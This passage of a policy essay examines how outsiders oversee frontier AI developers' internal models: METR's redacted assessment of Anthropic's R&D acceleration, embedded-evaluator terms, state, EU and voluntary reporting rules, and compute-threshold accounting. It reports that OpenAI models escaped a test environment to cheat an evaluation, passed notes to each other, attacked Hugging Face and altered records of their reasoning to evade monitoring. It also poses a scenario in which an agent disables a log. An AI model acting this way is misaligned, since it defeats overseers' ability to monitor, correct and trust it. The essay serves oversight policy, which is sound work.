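That interval understates the uncertainty, because METR could reasonably have done the analysis in other ways. The alternatives it tried gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

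Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump and progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. The internal models' scores make that explanation hard to maintain.

METR was more cautious about what caused the acceleration. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it was confident that growth in training compute was not the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement by people who had seen a lot of private data, and readers cannot recalculate it.

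### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the published argument has gaps, but doesn't give them the missing evidence. Some of the descriptions are incomplete because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

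METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. This is among the most alarming conclusions in the report, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

The company's reason is believable, since a detailed explanation of how a leading developer doubled its rate of progress would be very useful to its rivals. But the same redactions would hide evidence that was weaker than METR thought. Mowshowitz takes the report to imply that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, although METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. A second reader would be most useful for this kind of ambiguous evidence.

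Redaction does not always do this much damage. When METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside four companies in early 2026, it stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. The later subject was probably more sensitive, because it is hard to explain why research is speeding up without revealing how the company does it.

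### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The review shows more clearly what an insider can do. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors much the same. A reader would probably have assumed a speed-up of around 1.5 times.

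METR had also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

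The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it misled readers by giving an upper limit when Anthropic had a much more informative estimate, and by leaving out how uncertain that estimate was. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, which would be small for a quantity this hard to measure, the chance that the real figure was above 2 would be about 46%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was too high, and the best guess was 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%, which is higher than "not yet" suggests.

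METR found the problem by reading the private passage behind the public claim, recalculating the number, and asking whether the two versions would leave a reader with the same belief. An outsider could not have found it by reading the public report more closely, and a cryptographic proof would not have helped, because the claim was about the pace of a company's research, not a model's output. Any embedded evaluator can run METR's check on any important sentence, and it takes far less time than testing a model.

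The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. Its best defence is that it gave a reason in the private report to think the true figure was lower than its estimate. It also let METR publish the comparison, although it had the right to redact non-public information from the review. By September the public had a better figure, because Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz.

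METR's finding that progress had doubled does not by itself refute the August sentence, because Anthropic was describing how much faster AI made its research, while METR's doubling includes every cause. If progress went from a rate of 1 to a rate of 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without that help would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025. The evidence that the sentence misled people is the 1.97 figure in Anthropic's own files.

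### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

How much an insider can see and report depends on the agreement with the developer. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to six METR staff. It said it could not veto their reports and could require only narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's eleven weeks had started two months before the announcement, so the November reports may not show how the new terms will work. If they do, the permitted redactions are not narrow, because most of the key evidence was removed from those reports.

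OpenAI followed on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail, which allows a comparison.

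| | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Length | Eleven weeks | Six weeks, from early December |
| Payment | None, apart from free tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Subject | The speed of progress and AI's share in it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
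| Access | Internal data on training, compute and benchmarks; staff interviews | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many old transcripts and safety documents |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Timing | METR published a week after finishing | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for a delay |
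| Results on internal models | METR used them in its published estimate | Transluce may not publish them |

Neither assessor depends on a fee, which removes the most familiar reason for an auditor to go easy on a client. Both may also tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree.

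The last row of the table matters most for claims about unreleased models. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish findings only about released models. The public will learn nothing directly from this pilot about the models that outsiders are least able to test. The complete findings, including those on internal models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. This gives someone other than OpenAI's managers a chance to act on a bad result, but the committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

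Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting a different commitment, the White House accord that AI companies signed in September. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

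### Who may talk to the evaluators

Employees can tell evaluators what to look for, including which tests went badly and which results their colleagues distrust, which a company's documents may not record. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors may talk to employees, and none can see the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

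OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees, or ask the company for a statement about something they have learned informally. But an assessor with excellent access to one model could still not hear that a more worrying result exists elsewhere in the company.

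A dispute in October showed why employees might hesitate to speak to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

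These accounts partly overlap. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still send it something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders would need to see the messages to judge who is right. Either way, other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can end in dismissal. OpenAI's list of approved staff could help the people on it, because they know they may talk, but it doesn't help an engineer who isn't on the list and has seen something alarming.

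### Levels of access and assurance

Two scales help to place these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues describe how much an evaluator receives:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update to an existing model.
- **AL2** adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information. It suits a release with a significant jump in ability.
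- **AL3** gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. It suits a step change in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

They match the levels to three phrases in the European Union's code of practice, which accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes as appropriate but does not define these phrases.

Transluce's pilot falls between AL1 and AL2. Reading a model's chain of thought still counts as black-box access on this scale, but the old transcripts and safety documents are much more than minimal information. METR's work at Anthropic doesn't fit the scale well because METR received AL3-level information but had little need to inspect a model's internals to study a company's rate of progress.

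Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

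METR's assessment of Anthropic comes close to AAL-2. It examined the company instead of a single model, drew on interviews as well as documents, and checked published claims against private ones. But it still used figures that Anthropic supplied. To deceive METR about the acceleration, Anthropic would have had to alter its benchmark records and get about fifteen employees to tell a consistent story. That would be difficult and risky, but METR could not rule it out. Transluce's pilot looks more like a thorough AAL-1, because its subject was narrower and OpenAI selected the material.

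Both scales describe the evaluator's position, and readers can be in a much weaker one. METR could base its judgement on nearly everything it saw, while the public could use only what remained after redaction. Brundage and colleagues accept public summaries if boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full report. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts they depend on change. METR's estimate describes Anthropic in October, and a new internal model could make it outdated within weeks.

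Employees of METR, Transluce and Apollo co-wrote the proposal with Brundage and others. They know this work better than almost anyone, but they also helped write the standard by which others will judge their organisations.

### Is a good reputation enough?

Someone might reply that readers don't need the redacted evidence, because METR would ruin its reputation if it misrepresented what it saw. METR's record supports this argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the evidence, mainly a survey of 16 staff, did not adequately support that claim, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests. If METR had wanted to please Anthropic, it could have reported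 only that it agreed.

The November reports are harder to interpret. The statement that the public risk report understated the acceleration was clearly unwelcome to Anthropic. But the company may not have minded the finding that its models were improving twice as fast, since it was about to sell shares and its chief executive had been arguing that AI progress was dangerously quick. METR's willingness to publish that finding is therefore weak evidence of its independence. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the team changed its mind because of the data.

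Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

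Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its criticism of the August report. That criticism is evidence against the claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check, at least on what a company says in public. The point about authority still holds, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, METR could complain but could not force its way back in. Other evaluators would notice, and some might soften their next report without being asked.

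Reputation also keeps people honest only if others can discover their mistakes. OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score for o3, and four months later Epoch AI tested the released model and published a lower figure. Nobody outside Anthropic can check METR's reading of the redacted evidence in this way. If METR's estimate is wrong, METR can fairly say that it warned of high uncertainty, and readers won't know whether a more careful evaluator would have reached a different answer.

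Some of these problems can be fixed. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want an official body to oversee AI auditors, as one already oversees accounting firms in the United States.

### Trusting an evaluator instead of the evidence

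A deeper objection is that relying on even a perfectly independent evaluator means taking the evaluator's word instead of the developer's. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, largely accepts this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks other scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but that they should be able to read the report and reach their own conclusions on difficult scientific questions, without having to trust the evaluator's judgement.

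Cotra gives several reasons to publish as much of the evidence as possible. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. Outside scientists, who gain less than company employees from fast progress, cannot contribute if they don't know the facts. Publication also exposes bad evaluators, since readers who see only a verdict cannot tell whether the investigation was careful. She cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as a good example. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but she believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

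The two reports of November 5 differ greatly by this standard. METR's evidence on the August risk report is public. Readers have Anthropic's sentence, the private passage and the figure of 1.97, so they can judge whether the sentence was fair. They can also examine the calculation behind the 1.9, although Anthropic supplied the scores for its internal models. For the absence of bottlenecks, and probably for much of AI's 80% share, readers have little more than METR's opinion.

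That opinion is still some evidence, because METR saw far more than any other outsider, had no fee at stake, and contradicted its host on another matter the same day. A reader who thought in October that Anthropic's progress had probably not accelerated should have been less confident of that in November. But the reader should hold METR's view less firmly than its staff do, because the evidence could be interpreted in several ways and only one outside group has examined it.

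A second evaluator could read the redacted evidence under the same restrictions and publish a separate verdict. If the two disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous, without Anthropic revealing any of it. Agreement would be more convincing if the second group had different expectations about AI and did not share an office with people from the industry. Anthropic could also seal the unredacted report now so that others could check it later, when its contents no longer help competitors. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress could subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

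## What should overseers of internal deployment be told?

A subpoena would give Congress one report on one company, but officials need regular information to oversee models that developers already use internally. Many rules require that information only when a model is released. In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their public release, as Newsday (2026) reported. Participation is voluntary, and even a company that takes part could use a model internally for a year before releasing it and submit nothing for the first eleven months. It would never have to submit anything about a model it didn't release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House in September to publish its confidential framework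 for these reviews.

### Harm before release

Developers now let internal models write code, run experiments and operate company systems, so harm can occur long before rules tied to release apply. Thieves can steal the weights, an employee can misuse a model that has no safeguards, and an agent can exceed its instructions and access computers that belong to someone else. A model with a hidden flaw can pass it on by writing training data or safety checks for its successor.

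One of these harms occurred in 2026. In July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's models carried out the attack. The models had broken out of a test environment to cheat on an OpenAI evaluation, and had been passing notes to one another for months. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Apollo Research pointed out that a review before release would have come too late.

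The models attacked during a test, not during ordinary work for staff, so a reporting rule limited to "use" might miss a similar case. The rule should also cover tests in which a model has tools and could reach a network. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent where the model has been used. An overseer needs to know which safeguards were on inside the company as well as which ones customers will get.

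### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who receives what | When | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The law gives the office no express power to inspect; the Attorney General can sue |
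| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The state receives disclosures and incident reports; the public gets risk-management documents | From January 2027 | The Department of Financial Services can write rules and enforce them |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In effect | The EU's AI Office receives safety frameworks and reports on models | Model reports are due by the time a model goes on the market | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
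| White House Accord | Voluntary | A committee of the company's own board receives auditors' reports | Companies must hire an auditor by December 31; the audit has no deadline | An auditor hired by the company |

### California's SB 53

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as the first state law on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than a certain amount of compute. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use.

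The law does cover internal use in other ways. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

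The summary could contain very little. The developer chooses how to assess the risk and condenses its own assessment, and the law doesn't require the summary to name the models. The office must review reports of serious incidents but has no such duty for these summaries. The law also doesn't expressly let the office read the full assessment or test the model. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must keep them confidential. The office's first annual report, due in January 2027, will cover only incidents, in anonymised form.

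How much the law demands therefore depends heavily on what each company wrote in its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. Such wording makes a violation hard to prove, and a state can't enforce a promise that leaves the decision to the company. Companies have since revised their frameworks, so the scores are out of date.

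The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. This provision is the closest to covering capability claims, but it is narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim that a model had proved a theorem would fall outside the ban. Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" is a harder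 case. It appeared in a report about risk, but the company could argue that it described productivity. The law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and Anthropic had recorded a reason to think its estimate of just under two was too high. The ban is more likely to apply to a plain lie than to misleading wording.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition leaves it unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, the agents tried to cover their tracks and alter records of their reasoning. That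 may meet the first part of this definition, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot use such a request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company who can act on it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

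Employees are protected when they report concerns to certain recipients, but outside evaluators are not on the list. An employee who took a concern only to METR could not rely on this protection, which matters after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Engineers whose jobs don't involve these risks are not covered either, although an older California law protects employees more generally when they report violations. The legislature could make evaluators' interviews more useful by adding accredited evaluators to the list.

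### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. From January 1, 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law but gave broad powers to New York's Department of Financial Services (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A new office inside the department will be able to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience reading confidential records and questioning the companies that wrote them.

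The European Union relies more on disclosure to a regulator than on public reports. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted this contrast with California when SB 53 passed. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues report that signatories must give the AI Office their safety frameworks. The Code also calls for a report on each of the riskiest models before it goes on the market. The Act's original timetable allowed the AI Office to start enforcing these duties in August 2026.

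It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Its duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) suggests that a model has not been placed on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

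A developer could argue that an internal research model fits this description exactly. A regulator could reply that a model is essential to a chatbot sold in Europe if it writes most of the chatbot's code. The regulator could also reply that risks during development count, because the Code asks signatories to assess risk over a model's whole life. This second reply works best for a model that the company later releases, since the AI Office can then ask about its earlier history, and is much weaker for a model that the company never meant to release. The recital's wording favours the developer when a model does only research, and the regulator when the company's products depend on it. Many internal models do research and also support products, so the AI Office should publish its interpretation before a dispute forces it to.

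### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers models during training as well as deployment, so it applies whether or not a model is released. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three.

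On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

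If the companies keep to these dates, most will have more internal checking than when Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks. Seven of the twelve got 0% for internal audit. But under the accord, reports go no further than each company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. A government official could learn that every company had hired an auditor but not what the auditors found.

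### A claim made to investors

Companies have to be more careful when they sell shares, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains an untrue or misleading claim about something important to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is covered by that law. According to Rijo, an amended version in early November added text about AI safety. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

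Legal liability gives readers several reasons to take the sentence seriously. Investors who sue do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation, so they had a financial reason to ask what the claim was based on. In a lawsuit, investors could demand internal records, which readers of a system card cannot do. Calling something an expectation doesn't remove the risk of liability. The legal protection for many company forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, and the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis.

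The sentence still omits the size of the expected speed-up, the date, the model and what Anthropic had observed. The company might have measured its current models and found them below the threshold, or decided that its forecast made the measurement unnecessary. The difference matters because METR had already said it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. An overseer should ask for the observed figure and the forecast separately.

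Under securities law, declaring that a threshold has been met is also often the safer choice for a company, because investors usually sue over dangers it hid and seldom over dangers it exaggerated. In this case the declaration might attract buyers too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan while playing down the danger. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if it were purely bad news for the company.

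The law protects people who lose money on the shares, but a bystander injured by a model would have no claim under it. No one has to test a model before the offering either, because US securities regulators review companies' disclosures and don't run evaluations. The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy that went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so a company that says it has met a threshold should state which version it means. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the policy's new regular risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

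### A minimum report

An overseer with little time has to decide which models to examine first and whether to ask the company to change anything. Five kinds of information would be enough for that:

1. A list of the models in internal use, with the date each one came into use and a commitment to its weights. Without a full list, a company could report fully on its second-strongest model and leave out the strongest.
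2. Each model's lead over the best model that the public can query, from any company.
3. How much the company uses the model, and for what. Ten researchers asking questions create less risk than thousands of agents writing the company's security software.
4. What the model may do without a person's approval, such as changing code, spending money, starting training runs or reaching the internet, and which safeguards and monitors are on.
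5. Known failures, including attempts to avoid monitoring, with the date and what the company did about each one.

Developers save too many checkpoints to list them all. The report could cover any checkpoint that more than 50 employees use, and any that can act outside a sealed test environment. The second condition would have missed a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face if the company didn't know the models could get out, so the report should also cover any checkpoint being tested for hacking ability, even when the company believes the environment is sealed.

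The company's lead over public models is the hardest item to report well. To measure it, the company should give its internal model and the best public model the same tasks, scaffold and budget. Suppose the internal model completes 60% of a set of long software tasks and the public model completes 36%. If public models have been gaining four points a month, the internal model is about six months ahead. The overseer can check the public model's score by running that model on the same tasks, but needs an evaluator inside the company to check the internal model's score. If the internal model scores close to 100%, the company should add harder tasks.

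These items are most useful together. A model that is a year ahead but can only answer questions may be less urgent than one that is two months ahead and approves changes to the company's monitoring software. A summary that gave only an overall risk rating, such as "low", would hide that difference.

### Six months of internal use

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on January 11, 2027, and releases it on July 12. The table compares what officials would receive under the existing rules and under the minimum report. The reporting times in the last column are illustrative.

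| Date in 2027 | What happens | Existing rules | Minimum report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Staff and agents begin using the model for 200,000 tasks a week | No notice required in California | Within a week: the model's name, six-month lead, purposes and permissions |
| February 22 | An agent switches off a log to finish a job | A report to California by March 9, if the company decides that the event meets the definition | An account of the failure within three days |
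| March 29 | The model gains permission to start training runs, and use rises to 2 million tasks a week | A quarterly summary to California at about this time, with no required list of models or permissions | Notice before the permission changes |
| Mid-June | Release is a month away | Voluntary federal vetting can begin | An updated lead, now two months because rivals have released better models |
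| July 12 | The company releases the model | A public report in California | A final update, which officials can compare with the public report |

New York's law will be in force by then, so officials could also receive an incident report in February. Even so, they might not know in March that the model that had switched off a log could now start training runs. With the minimum report, they could ask the company to keep requiring a person's approval until it had explained the failure.

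The model does about 32 million tasks in the six months before its release. If the company had tested it on 10,000 similar tasks beforehand and seen no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean nearly 10,000 serious failures before release. The real number would probably be much lower, but the tests could not show that, so officials need to hear about failures as they occur. By mid-June, when federal vetting could start, the model would already have done nearly three-quarters of its pre-release work.

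### Secrecy, leaks and staff

Developers have good reasons not to publish such a report. Rivals could use a list of internal models and their leads to see how far behind they are, and thieves could use it to choose which weights to steal. The minimum report doesn't need to include weights, training methods or full transcripts, which can stay at the company for inspection. It can give each lead as a range, such as three to six months. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They suggest that companies could show some material on site to only part of an audit team.

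A leak from a regulator would still do damage. News that a listed company's best internal model was a year ahead, or had just attacked another firm, could move its share price. Officials who read the reports should be barred from trading in AI companies, and only a few people should have access. SB 53 already limits access to staff with a specific need to know. But withholding the reports from regulators would not keep the information safe, because companies can leak it themselves. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed an unannounced model.

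The public should eventually get a shorter version. When a company releases a model, it could publish the date on which internal use began and a summary of the failures it reported. For models it never releases, it could wait, say, six months and then publish the number in use and the largest lead. Readers could then check a company's past claims that its public model was its best. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information behind their published documents for five years, and the same rule could apply to the confidential reports.

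Regulators could read these reports without a large staff. If the six companies in the accord each listed ten models, at two pages per model, an office would have 120 pages to read every quarter. Checking the reports takes far more work. METR needed about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, so doing the same at all six companies every quarter would take around 15 specialists, and AI companies would compete to hire the same people. An office with five specialists could inspect two companies a quarter in that depth. It could choose one at random, so that every company faced some chance of inspection each quarter, and the other because of something in its reports.

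Private auditors could do part of the work. Brundage and colleagues favour them partly so that oversight does not depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed. The auditors hired under the accord could collect all five items in their first review, but the companies would have to agree to let them send the results to someone other than the board. New York's new office may be able to require the report by rule once its law takes effect. California could ask for the same five items on its submission form, although the legislature would probably have to change the law before the state could require all five.

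## Can compute thresholds work when only the developer knows the numbers?

California's duties on internal use apply only to "frontier models", which the law defines by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's rules for the riskiest models start from a similar threshold. A compute threshold lets officials decide whether to examine a model without first judging how capable it is. But usually only the developer knows how much compute a model used, and in December 2026 Anthropic said that outsiders had been getting it wrong.

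### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token of training text, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights count toward the total number of operations.

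Another estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run.

Suppose a model with 2×10¹¹ (200 billion) active parameters trains on 5×10¹³ (50 trillion) tokens. The first formula gives 6×10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 25,000 of them at 40% utilisation would finish training in about 69 days. An auditor with both sets of records could check whether they agree.

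The developer then uses another 5×10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. The total is now 1.1×10²⁶, which exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The total depends on which operations the developer counts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts and then trains on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six more. If the model trains on everything it writes, a quarter of the 5×10²⁵ operations are used for writing. A developer that counted only the training step would report a total of 9.75×10²⁵ and conclude that its model was just under the threshold.

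### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Under a recital to the Act, the total includes compute used for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

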